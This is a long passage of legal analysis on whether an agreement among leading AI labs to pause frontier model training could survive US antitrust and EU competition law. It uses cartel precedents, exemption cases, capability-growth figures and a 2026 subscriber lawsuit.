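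It is also somewhat uncertain which product is safer. The cleaning technology in *Car Emissions* already existed, and engineers could measure what it removed, but labs can only forecast the danger of a model that nobody has trained. A plaintiff might add that some safety improvements arrive with new models, so a halt could leave customers using older, less secure ones for longer. The labs could reduce this problem by continuing to update their existing models, but only if that work stayed below the agreed training level.

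### Do judges know enough about research halts?

The labs' best reply in the United States is that judges have seen hardly any agreements to stop research for the sake of safety, so they lack the experience that justifies the per se rule. Under that rule, judges condemn some agreements without a full inquiry because they have seen many like them and found almost all of them harmful.

In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that courts classify conduct as illegal per se "only after considerable experience with certain business relationships". The case concerned blanket licences, which let a broadcaster play any song in a huge catalogue for one fee. The composers were competitors who charged a common price through the organisations that represented them. This was literally price-fixing, but the Court refused to apply the per se rule.

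A halt seems to fit this principle quite well. Judges can predict the effect of idling kilns, because an idle kiln makes no cement. They know less about the effect of postponing a training run, which might have failed or produced a model that the lab would have decided not to release. Some of the researchers might also find a cheaper way to improve existing models in the meantime. A judge could reasonably want evidence before assuming that customers would be worse off.

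But inexperience was only one reason the composers' organisations succeeded. The blanket licence also gave broadcasters something no single composer could offer and saved them from negotiating with thousands of people. A halt by itself would give customers nothing new.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) helps the labs less than some accounts suggest. The NCAA had limited how many football games its members could show on television. Felstead cites the case to support his point about unfamiliar agreements. The U.S. Supreme Court did decline to apply the per se rule, but it said that this was not because courts lacked experience with such agreements. Its reason was that college football cannot exist unless the teams agree on some restraints, such as the rules of the game. That reason does not apply to training a model, which a lab can do without any agreement with its rivals.

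The Court also explained that a court's unfamiliarity with an arrangement is a reason not to extend the per se rule to it. But restrictions on price and output among competitors are generally so likely to be harmful that a court need not first study the industry's special features.

The U.S. Supreme Court had applied that approach two years earlier in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). About 1,750 doctors, some 70 percent of those practising in Maricopa County, belonged to a foundation that approved health insurance plans. The members voted on the maximum fees they would accept from patients with those plans, but could charge less. The doctors said their agreement helped to contain costs, and a divided appeals court had thought the case needed a full trial on the agreement's purpose and effect.

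The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, four to three. It held that the agreement was illegal per se, even though it capped doctors' fees and judges had little antitrust experience with health care. Quoting *Socony*, the Court said that the Sherman Act establishes "one uniform rule applicable to all industries alike" for price-fixing. The labs therefore could not escape the per se rule just because AI is new and technical.

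One of the Court's reasons in *Maricopa* was that a common maximum fee might discourage doctors from trying difficult procedures and "deter experimentation and new developments". This reason applies especially strongly to a halt, because a halt would stop frontier experimentation directly, while in *Maricopa* the harm was a possible side effect of an agreement about fees.

*Maricopa* involved price-fixing, a familiar restraint, in an unfamiliar industry. The labs would answer that their restraint is itself unfamiliar, which is the situation the Court was discussing in *Broadcast Music*. They would add that the doctors did not claim their fee limits made treatment better, and that none of these decisions concerned an agreement to stop research.

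Much would then depend on how the judge described the halt. A judge could see it as a temporary suspension of hazardous research, which is new and deserves a closer look, or as an agreement among competitors not to make a better product, which is an ordinary output restriction in a new industry. The second description seems more accurate when the labs build nothing together and simply promise to stop, since a training run is how a lab makes what it sells. But it isn't so clearly right that every judge would adopt it, and one already troubled by the evidence of danger might welcome a respectable reason to hear more. The argument that the halt restrains training rather than sales gives the labs a better chance of avoiding the per se rule than the safety motive alone.

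Even if the labs avoided per se condemnation, they could lose without a long trial. Felstead describes an intermediate "quick look" test, which courts can use when anyone with a basic understanding of economics could see that an arrangement would harm customers. The defendants must then justify the arrangement without the plaintiff first proving its effects in detail. The labs could also lose under the full rule of reason. The NCAA avoided per se condemnation and still lost, largely because the trial judge had found that colleges would have televised many more games without its television plan. Customers challenging a halt would try to prove that the labs would have released better models sooner without it, and the labs would struggle to deny that.

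## Does it matter that the halt is temporary?

The labs' remaining claim is that customers would lose improvements only for a while. A halt might last six months, after which every lab could train again with the same staff and chips.

If anything, a time limit makes a halt look more like a crisis cartel, because crisis cartels are usually temporary too. The cement makers planned to idle their kilns for only two years, since companies that expect a slump to end have little reason to agree on cuts that outlast it. Even agreements to close plants for good tend to have an end date. The slides by van de Walle de Ghelcke (2012) in *Crisis Cartels* list "limited in time" as a main characteristic of restructuring agreements, in which companies jointly reduce an industry's capacity.

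Making the halt temporary would not change its classification either. If a US court applied the rule in *Socony*, the offence would be complete as soon as the labs agreed, however short the planned halt. In the European Union, the time limits in the Irish beef plan made no difference at the classification stage.

### One meeting about dealers' commissions

Competitors can breach EU law with very little contact. The European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) concerned the five companies with mobile phone networks in the Netherlands. Their representatives met on June 13, 2001, and discussed cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for selling subscriptions. The cut was to take effect around September 1. The Dutch competition authority fined all five companies.

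A Dutch court asked whether it should presume that companies that had met only once had acted on what they learned from one another. The judges who answered said that it should, as long as the companies stayed in the market and could not prove otherwise. A complicated cartel may need regular meetings over many years, but a single meeting may be enough for "a one-off alteration in market conduct" that concerns one aspect of competition.

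This ruling is about the number of meetings, not the length of the restriction, so it does not directly answer the labs' argument. But its reasoning works against them, because an agreement to stop training is a one-off change that a few chief executives could settle in a single meeting. The judges also said that conduct has an anticompetitive object if it is capable of harming competition. The actual harm matters only for the fine and for damages. A short duration is mainly evidence that the harm was small, so it would help the labs only when fines and damages are set.

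The judges added that an exchange of information between competitors has an anticompetitive object if it removes uncertainty about the "timing, extent and details" of a planned change. Labs in a halt would probably have to tell each other which training runs they were stopping and when they could restart them. They would still know this after the halt, and a court would presume that they used it when deciding what to train next, so some of the halt's effect on competition could outlast the halt.

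### Where duration counts

Duration matters much more once a court considers how much harm an agreement did. Under the US rule of reason, a shorter restraint is generally easier to defend. Justice Brandeis upheld the Chicago grain rule partly because it applied for only a small part of the day. In the European Union, a time limit could help the labs show that the halt was no more restrictive than necessary, a condition of exemption.

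Damages also depend on duration. In the earlier example, a subscriber paying $20 a month lost $24 from a six-month delay, or $4 a month, so she would have lost $8 from a two-month delay. Because US courts triple antitrust damages, a million such subscribers could claim $72 million for the six-month delay and $24 million for the two-month delay.

A short halt would also make it harder for customers to get an injunction, a court order to stop. A six-month halt would probably end before a trial, so customers would have to ask for an emergency order, and a judge might hesitate to grant one while the labs were warning of a catastrophe. But the case could continue after the halt ended, because the labs might agree to another. A court could prohibit them from doing so, much as the consent decree in the smog case prohibited future agreements to delay pollution devices.

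### Plants that close and plants that reopen

European officials' openness to crisis agreements has depended on whether the industry will need the capacity again. Overcapacity is structural if demand has fallen for good, and cyclical if demand is likely to recover.

Suppose the cement makers' region will never again need more than 6 million tonnes a year, so eight of the 20 kilns are no longer needed. If each kiln costs €2 million a year to maintain, closing all eight saves €16 million annually. Each company would rather its rivals closed their kilns, so an agreement may bring the savings sooner, and customers might eventually share them.

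Now suppose demand will return to 10 million tonnes in two years. The companies will need all their kilns then, so they keep paying the €16 million while eight kilns stand idle. An agreement to idle them saves none of that money and mainly makes cement more expensive until demand recovers.

Kokkoris, in *Should Crisis Cartels Exist amid Crises?*, describes structural overcapacity in European industry after the 1979 oil shock, made worse by growing international competition. The European Commission later exempted the agreements on synthetic fibres and Dutch bricks that the beef processors cited, but it has not granted such exemptions freely. *Competition law enforcement* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, summarises the Commission's position that market forces should normally remove unnecessary capacity, and that there might be a case for joint action only if the overcapacity is structural.

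In its submission to a February 2011 OECD forum, published in *Crisis Cartels*, the United States said that its antitrust law does not provide for "any special treatment of cartels" in a downturn. The distinction between structural and cyclical overcapacity is therefore of little use to the labs in a US court. In the European Union, it helps them only in seeking an exemption, because the Irish beef plan was a restriction by object even though the plants were going to close permanently.

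This distinction is awkward for the labs, because they would suspend their most advanced work while customers still wanted the results and promise to restart it later. That is more like idling good kilns during a slump than closing obsolete ones. It may even be harder to defend, because the cement makers had more capacity than their customers could use. The labs could fairly reply that a halt protects the public and has nothing to do with overcapacity, but then they could not rely on the European decisions about restructuring.

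### How much a six-month halt would forgo

The labs' best argument is that a reversible restriction does less lasting harm. An industry that scraps a plant or pays a competitor to leave cannot easily undo it. After a halt, the same labs could compete again with the same equipment. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly models would have improved during the halt.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. Task length is the time a human expert would take, not the time the model takes.

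In June 2026, Felstead cited METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-month halt would forgo one and a half doublings, or about a 2.8-fold increase. If the best model could handle a ten-hour task at the start of the halt, the labs would have had a model that could handle a 28-hour task six months later if they had kept training.

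The same calculation gives these factors for other halts and other rates of progress:

| Time horizon doubles every | 3-month halt | 6-month halt | 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the seven-month figure as the trend for 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data. The three-month figure is an assumption to show what would happen if progress became even faster.

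The rate of doubling seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the rate changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the doubling time is four months, a 10 percent error either way would put the factor for a six-month halt between about 2.6 and 3.2. The time horizons are much less certain. One type of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low, and METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

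The factor of 2.8 is better evidence of how far frontier development would fall behind than of what customers would pay to avoid the delay. METR mostly tests AI on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, and many customers use AI for other things, so the factor does not mean that customers would lose almost two-thirds of the value of AI.

If progress resumed at the old rate after the halt, customers would remain six months behind. A year after the halt began, models would reach 28-hour tasks, when they could otherwise have reached 80-hour tasks. The labs might close some of the gap if they used the smaller runs still allowed during the halt to find better training methods. The gap would also matter less if progress was about to slow anyway. Anthropic has conceded, in a passage Felstead quotes, that apparently exponential trends "may actually turn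 out to be S-curves", which rise steeply and then level off.

The length of a halt therefore matters more than the length of an ordinary capacity cut. A second year of idle kilns costs cement buyers about as much as the first, but with a four-month doubling time, extending a halt from six months to twelve raises the factor from 2.8 to 8.

### An end date or a safety condition

A halt with a fixed end date is easier for a court to assess. Customers know the most they could lose, and a judge can check the limit without understanding the science. But the danger might not end on the same date. If researchers solved the problem after two months, the last four months of a six-month halt would protect nobody. If they needed longer than six months, the labs would resume training while the danger remained.

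A halt that lasts until the models meet a safety condition, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, fits the labs' explanation better. But nobody knows at the start how long that will take. If it took 18 months, the factor would be about 23 with a four-month doubling time. If the labs had to prove that a new model could never cause a catastrophe, they might never succeed, and the halt could become permanent.

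Someone also has to decide when the labs have met a safety condition. Labs that were saving money on training might be slow to finish the research. If they all had to agree before anyone could resume, the slowest lab could hold back the rest, as the carmakers' rule allegedly allowed one company to do. A lab that expected to win the race might instead declare its model safe too early. An independent evaluator would reduce both problems. Letting each lab resume as soon as its own model passed would also help, because the labs would then compete to solve the safety problem first.

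The labs could combine the two approaches by ending the halt after six months or when the models met the condition, whichever came sooner. Any extension would require new evidence of danger. This is probably the easiest version to defend in court, because it limits the harm to customers and avoids prolonging the halt unnecessarily. Some safety researchers would object that training might resume before anyone had fixed the problem. A long series of extensions would make the time limit much less convincing.

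### Permissions given during the pandemic

Governments sometimes let competitors cooperate in an emergency. Oxera's *Crisis cartels* (2021) distinguishes coordination that a government allows or encourages during a downturn from cartels that form without permission. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US and EU officials gave some time-limited permissions of this kind.

In spring 2020, outbreaks closed many US pork processing plants or reduced their capacity. Farmers were left with hogs that had grown too heavy for the plants' equipment, so nobody would buy them. The National Pork Producers Council, the farmers' trade association, wanted to help them kill the animals humanely and asked the Justice Department whether it would object.

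On May 15, Delrahim (2020), the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replied in *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure* that the department did not currently intend to challenge the plan. That assurance lasted one year and covered only conduct arising directly from the pandemic.

The time limit narrowed the permission in the Justice Department's letter but was not the basis for it. The Department of Agriculture would direct and supervise most of the cooperation, and each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill. The Justice Department also understood that farmers would kill only hogs they could not sell because of the reduced plant capacity. The letter did not approve a joint decision to produce less, so it is not a precedent for a joint cut in supply, even a temporary one. Delrahim warned that the Justice Department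 would have "serious concerns" if companies in the industry coordinated in ways that facilitated output restrictions.

The European Commission's April 2020 comfort letter on medicines is no more similar to a halt. A comfort letter is an informal assurance that the Commission does not see a competition problem. This one let makers of generic medicines cooperate temporarily during a shortage of hospital medicines for COVID-19 patients. Those companies wanted to increase supply, whereas the labs would be asking to restrict it.

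A similar letter would give the labs only limited protection. Delrahim's letter described the Justice Department's own intentions and reserved its right to sue if the conduct turned out to be anticompetitive. Felstead notes that federal enforcement decisions do not bind state attorneys general, and the labs' customers could also sue.

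## Can protection from catastrophe justify the restriction?

If an EU court found that a halt restricted competition, the labs could still defend it on the basis of its benefits, provided they met all four conditions of Article 101(3).

In the sustainability chapter of its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission explained how it applies the four conditions to agreements with wider social benefits. Most of the chapter's examples concern the environment, but one concerns fat in processed food, so a public health benefit would also fit. The Guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the best available guide to how the Commission would assess a halt.

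### Can stopping research count as progress?

The first condition is that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission interprets this broadly and accepts less polluting ways of making a product as an improvement. By the same reasoning, a way of training models that is less likely to cause a disaster would be an improvement in production, so the labs might meet the condition even though a halt is meant to delay technical progress.

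The benefit must also be "objective, concrete and verifiable". Companies that claim their agreement will reduce water pollution, for example, must explain exactly how and estimate by how much. The labs would therefore have to say what would happen during the halt to make later models safer. A six-month halt might make them safer if researchers used it to develop a reliable way to detect a dangerous model, but not if the labs merely waited. The labs would also have to show that the researchers needed the halt to do this work.

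### Washing machines that paid for themselves

The most encouraging precedent for the labs is a 1997 agreement among European manufacturers to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. EU labels graded the machines from A to G. The manufacturers would drop most machines in categories E, F and G at the end of that year and most in category D two years later. They had about 90 percent of the market, and later 95 percent. The four categories made up 10 to 11 percent of sales.

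The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), which lawyers call *CECED* after the manufacturers' association, found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition but exempted it anyway. More efficient machines cost more, but buyers would recover the difference through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average.

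The Commission then considered the benefits to people other than the buyers. Power stations would burn less fuel, and the Commission valued each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided at €41 to €61. Counting other pollutants as well, it estimated that the benefits to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. It added that this would give users a fair share of the benefits even if no individual buyer saved money.

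The labs would rely heavily on that last remark. If benefits to society are enough, a halt that prevented a catastrophe would easily meet the second condition, a fair share for consumers. But the Commission's decision did not depend on the remark, because buyers were also saving money. The manufacturers also planned to replace each old machine with a better one, so the agreement did not directly reduce output. A halt, by contrast, would leave subscribers with an older model and no saving.

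The manufacturers also had the advantage of being able to ask for an exemption in advance. Since 2004, companies have generally had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions, and defend that judgment if someone challenges it.

### Five Dutch coal plants

A Dutch plan from 2013 is a closer comparison. Electricity producers agreed to close five coal plants built in the 1980s, three at the start of 2016 and two in the middle of 2017. The plants made up about 10 percent of the country's generating capacity. The plan was part of a national energy accord between employers, unions, environmental groups and government bodies. At the industry's request, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) assessed whether the closures complied with competition law.

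Competitors were jointly withdrawing capacity, and their main stated reason was to protect others from harm caused by their product. Their customers would pay more for the same electricity. A halt has the same structure, unlike the agreement in *CECED*, which at least gave buyers a better washing machine. The Dutch producers also had overcapacity and poor returns, like the members of a crisis cartel, but ACM did not think this changed the assessment.

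In ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt*, the authority estimated that the closures would raise the wholesale price of electricity by about 0.9 percent. That would cost Dutch users €75 million a year from 2016 to 2021. It set this against the value of cleaner air:

| Pollutant | Yearly reduction | Value per kilogram | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
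| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The total came to about €30 million a year, which left users €45 million worse off. ACM concluded that the producers had not shown they met the conditions for exemption.

The result depended heavily on ACM giving almost no weight to the reduction in carbon dioxide emissions. The closures would have cut emissions by 4.7 million tonnes a year. At the values the Commission used in *CECED*, that would have been worth between €193 million and €287 million a year, several times the cost to users. ACM gave it so little weight because an EU system of tradable permits limits total emissions. If the Dutch producers burned less coal, they would need fewer permits, and companies elsewhere could use the spare ones to emit more.

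A lab outside the halt could have a similar effect. If the participating labs needed fewer chips, an outside lab might rent the spare ones and train the dangerous model itself. The comparison is not exact, because someone will probably use a spare emission permit, whereas an outside lab may not have the researchers or the money to take over the work. But the participating labs would still have to show how much of the danger the halt would remove.

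ACM was strict about evidence too. The producers said they would commit to investing in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead, but ACM found no direct causal link between the closures and that benefit. When the producers disputed its forecasts, ACM replied that it could not resolve the uncertainty in their favour because they bore the burden of proof. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are far more uncertain than forecasts of electricity prices.

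The analysis is a limited precedent because it was an informal opinion and ACM never examined whether the closures were necessary or how much competition would remain. Critics complained that ACM had undervalued the benefits. In ACM's *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, a board member replied that ACM had not done a full social cost-benefit analysis and had expressed no view on whether the closures were socially desirable. ACM has since become more flexible about environmental agreements, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch competition authority offers more leeway for environmental sustainability initiatives* (2020).

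The Dutch legislature later required coal plants to close. The European Commission notes that the law gave most of them five to ten years to close, while the Hemweg plant had to close by January 1, 2020. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, companies are not liable for an anticompetitive agreement if public authorities compelled them to make it, but official encouragement alone does not protect them.

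### Which benefits reach the customers?

*CECED* and the Dutch analysis leave some doubt about how far out-of-market benefits count, meaning benefits to people other than the buyers of the restricted product. In the 2023 Guidelines, the European Commission took a narrower position than in its remark about washing machines. Companies can rely on a collective benefit, one that reaches a wider part of society, only if they can do all of the following:

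- describe the benefit clearly and provide evidence that it has occurred or is likely to;
- define who receives it;
- show that their customers "substantially overlap" with those people or form part of them;
- show that the customers' own share of the benefit, with any other benefits they receive, outweighs the harm to them.

In the Commission's first example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so the companies can count that benefit. In its second, shoppers who buy clothes made of sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields, so the companies could not count the water and fertiliser saved there as a collective benefit to those shoppers. They could count only what the shoppers would willingly pay to protect the land.

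AI subscribers are more like the drivers if the danger is a pandemic or other catastrophe that could reach them, and more like the shoppers if it is an attack on a distant city. The Commission adds that a substantial overlap is less likely when a benefit is spread across a large part of society. The labs could reply that all their individual subscribers belong to the threatened population and so "form part" of the group that benefits.

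The labs could also count what subscribers would be willing to pay to protect other people, as in the cotton example. They would need evidence of what subscribers want, because the Commission warns companies not to project their own preferences onto consumers.

A column in PYMNTS (2023) praised the Commission for restoring guidance on environmental agreements, but criticised it for leaving unclear how much collective benefits count and for imposing a heavy burden of proof. Both criticisms would matter for a halt, because its collective benefit could be enormous and almost impossible to measure.

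### A break-even calculation

Suppose a halt delays better models and costs each subscriber €60. Subscribers who sued four labs in September 2026 claimed this kind of loss, arguing that an alleged slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Economists compare that loss with a lower risk of death by using the amounts people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay €40 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay €4 million to prevent one expected death, and in that sense they value a life at €4 million.

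The halt breaks even for a subscriber when the reduction in her risk of death, multiplied by €4 million, equals €60:

€60 ÷ €4,000,000 = 0.000015

That is 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 67,000. For a million subscribers, the halt would cost €60 million and would have to save 15 of their lives on average to break even. If it reduced the risk by more than 0.0015 percentage points, subscribers would be better off even without counting the benefit to anyone else.

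Part of the safety benefit therefore goes to customers in the affected market. Most of the people a halt protected might never buy anything from an AI company, and their share of the benefit would fall outside that market. But subscribers also face the risk, and their share of the benefit may be enough to compensate them. ACM could count cleaner air for a similar reason, since Dutch electricity users breathe it too, but the cleaner air was not worth enough to those users to compensate them.

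The less deadly a catastrophe would be, the more the halt must reduce its probability. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the halt must make it 0.0015 percentage points less likely. If it would kill one person in ten, the reduction must be 0.015 points, and if it would kill one in a hundred, 0.15 points.

Including business customers would raise these figures, because the Commission also counts companies that use a product as consumers. If the halt cost these companies €540 million on top of the subscribers' €60 million, the total harm would be ten times as large. The halt would then have to save 150 of the million subscribers on average, unless the labs could show other benefits, for instance to people who buy from those companies.

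Timing matters less. Subscribers would bear the cost immediately, while the benefit might come years later, and the Commission requires companies to discount future benefits. At 5 percent a year, preventing a death ten years from now is worth about €2.5 million today. This would raise the break-even reduction for a €60 loss only from 0.0015 to about 0.0024 percentage points.

### What the labs would have to prove about the risk

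The break-even figure is low, but the labs would have to prove that a halt reduces risk by more than that. Suppose experts think the next generation of models has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. That adds 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, to each subscriber's risk of death, and the halt must remove 15 percent of this added risk to break even. If experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, the added risk is only 0.0001 percentage points, and even removing all of it would be worth less than €60 to each subscriber.

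Both estimates may seem reasonable, and no court could check either against past catastrophes. ACM had emissions forecasts from an established model and standard prices for each pollutant, while the labs would have test results, expert opinion and arguments about what a more capable model might do.

Where companies lack the data for a quantitative analysis, the Commission may accept other evidence of a clear benefit to their customers, as long as the benefit is more than marginal. It also says that reports from public authorities and recognised academic organisations may be particularly valuable. If a government institute found that a particular model could help someone make a pathogen, a judge would probably give its report more weight than the labs' own predictions.

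A judge would have good reason to insist on specific evidence. If the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny reduction in its probability could justify almost any restriction, and a company could always claim such a reduction. Companies could use the same reasoning to defend a permanent halt, or an agreement to stop much safer kinds of research.

The halt must also remove the danger, not just postpone it. If the labs resumed training after six months with the same methods and safeguards, subscribers would gain little more than a six-month delay before facing much the same risk. The labs would need to show what they expected to learn during the halt and why that knowledge would make the next models safer.

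An outside lab could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose the safety work done during the halt would remove 30 percent of the danger in the first example, but an outside lab keeps training and adds back half of what was removed. Subscribers would then just break even. If the lab added back more than half, the halt would leave them worse off. The Commission makes a similar point about washing machines. If only two of ten producers drop their polluting models, customers can buy polluting models from the other eight.

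### Do the labs need to stop together?

The third condition is that every restriction is indispensable. The Commission examines this before it considers whether consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, because it does not weigh the benefits of unnecessary restrictions. The labs would have to show that both the agreement and each of its terms were reasonably necessary, and that no less restrictive method was economically practicable.

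The labs have a fairly good argument for cooperating in some way. The Commission accepts that a company may be unable to act alone because it would pay for the improvement while its competitors took advantage. A lab that stops training alone has this problem. In *CECED*, the Commission also rejected information campaigns as an alternative, because people choosing a washing machine don't consider the pollution it causes for others. People choosing an AI model probably also give little thought to the danger it creates for strangers.

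The labs would find it harder to show that they must all stop training. The Commission generally prefers a common minimum standard that lets each company exceed it. The labs could agree on a safety test, for example, and let any lab whose model passed continue training. If they stopped every run above a certain size, they would have to explain why they could not distinguish safe runs from dangerous ones. As under the Wouters exception, they would also have to show that withholding dangerous models from sale would not be enough.

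Existing regulation could weaken the labs' case further. The Commission says companies do not need an agreement to meet duties the law already imposes on each of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The labs would therefore have to show that a halt would achieve substantially more than the Act, or achieve its aims more quickly or at lower cost.

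Regulation does not rule out cooperation, but regulation and the possibility of a shared test together make a broad halt hard to justify under this condition. A broad halt might well benefit subscribers overall and still fail the condition, because a narrower halt would have protected them just as well.

### How much competition would remain?

The fourth condition is that the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. This looks difficult to meet when every leading lab takes part. The Commission requires some competition to remain "regardless of the extent of the benefits", so on a literal reading the labs could fail this condition even if they proved that a halt would save millions of lives.

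The Commission accepts, however, that an agreement can cover a whole industry if the companies still compete vigorously on at least one important feature, such as price. In its Guidelines, it describes a hypothetical agreement among nearly all washing machine producers to phase out models that account for 35 percent of sales, and considers it likely to qualify. In *CECED*, large retailers had said that price, brand and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy efficiency.

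During a halt, the labs would still compete on the price, speed and reliability of their existing models, and on the apps built around them. That may be most of what matters to a customer who wants a cheap assistant to draft letters, but a company that wants AI to do difficult research probably cares most about the model's capability. Since a halt would also ease the pressure to cut prices, the labs would need evidence that customers still switched between them and that prices still responded to competition.

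Much depends on which products a court considers. A good deal of competition would remain among all AI models on sale, but if the court treated new frontier models as a separate group, the labs would have stopped competing across that entire group.

The halt's short duration could help justify it. The Commission says companies may eliminate competition for a limited period if this does not affect how competition develops afterwards. Its example is an agreement to temporarily limit production of one version of a product while introducing a more sustainable substitute. The labs could similarly describe a halt as a temporary limit on one kind of model while they develop safer ones.

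But a halt could easily affect later competition. A lab that was three months from overtaking its rivals might no longer be on course to do so after the halt. The labs might also know much more about each other's plans. To rely on the exception for limited periods, the labs would have to show that they could resume as independent competitors, which is harder to prove than that training would restart on a certain date.

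The second and fourth conditions are also hard to satisfy together. A strong lab outside the halt would preserve competition but might create the danger the halt was meant to prevent. If every capable lab took part, the safety case would be stronger, but much less competition would remain. The labs could satisfy both conditions only if everyone who could create the danger joined and competition on price or service remained strong.

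### Why a US court would not do the calculation

US judges have generally refused to accept harm in one market in exchange for benefits elsewhere. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank*. Two banks wanted a merger that would have given them at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the four counties around Philadelphia. They argued that a larger bank could compete with New York's banks for very large loans and would bring business to the city.

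The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if more competition in one market could excuse less in another, companies could keep merging until each was as large as the industry leader. It also held that "some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits" could not justify an anticompetitive merger. It said judges were not equipped to make that choice, and Congress had already made it by deciding to protect competition, knowing that "some price might have to be paid".

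That case concerned the merger statute, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to an agreement between competitors in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972). Small grocery chains had formed a cooperative, Topco, to supply them with own-brand goods, which each member could sell only in its own territory. The trial judge found that any harm to competition in Topco goods was "far outweighed" by the members' greater ability to compete with the national chains.

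The Court did not dispute that finding. It held that the judge should never have weighed the two, because an agreement among competitors to divide territories is illegal per se. It said it had created per se rules partly because judges cannot meaningfully compare lost competition in one part of the economy with gains in another. In its view, only Congress could make that trade, and private companies were "too keenly aware of their own interests" to be trusted with it.

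Justice Blackmun thought the decision would help the biggest chains grow, but considered the per se rule too well established to oppose. Chief Justice Burger dissented because the Court had not first examined the economic facts. Courts have since become more lenient towards restrictions that serve a real joint business like Topco, but a bare halt would not be part of one.

The banks and the grocers claimed they would increase competition elsewhere. The labs would claim to save lives, which is even further from the kind of benefit US judges will count. The break-even calculation places part of that benefit inside the market, but this would not solve the problem. Some of the engineers' clients would presumably have used the safer buildings themselves, and the Court still refused to count safety as a justification. A US judge could accept that a halt left every subscriber better off overall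 and still reject the defence, because the benefit came from restricting competition.

US law is not completely settled on whether benefits in one market can justify harm in another. In *Alston*, the Court was willing to weigh a benefit to sports viewers against harm to college athletes, but only because the athletes had not objected to the comparison. In the Philadelphia case, it left open the possibility of allowing a merger needed to keep a bank solvent, and suggested in a footnote that the failing-company defence might be somewhat broader for banks because a bank's collapse does more damage to the public. The footnote is a rare sign that harm to outsiders could matter in an antitrust case, but it concerned an existing defence for companies close to ruin, whereas the labs would be healthy companies holding back a product their customers wanted.

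## How do the 2026 lawsuit and the enforcers treat the safety motive?

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* (No. 3:26-cv-10693), they claim that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. A slowdown is milder than a halt, but it raises the same question about motive. The plaintiffs have chosen not to argue that the labs invented their safety fears.

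### An agreement made in public

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent everyone else in the country who pays for those services. They are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

Price-fixing cases often depend on leaked emails or on a member of the cartel who confesses. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint in *Buist* contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and on what executives said openly, and they write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The accounts by Stan and Huamani give this sequence:

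| Date in 2026 | Public event | Role in the plaintiffs' case |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees of the leading labs sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination takes shape |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his essay on pacing the frontier | Offer |
| September 12 | Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agree with him | Acceptance |
| September 14 | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation | Intent to proceed despite the legal risk |
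| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, says the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | Confirmation |

Amodei wrote that the US government should mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs reply that no such waiver exists, Congress has enacted no exemption, and no agency ordered the labs to do anything. They treat Amodei's request as evidence that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they intended to coordinate.

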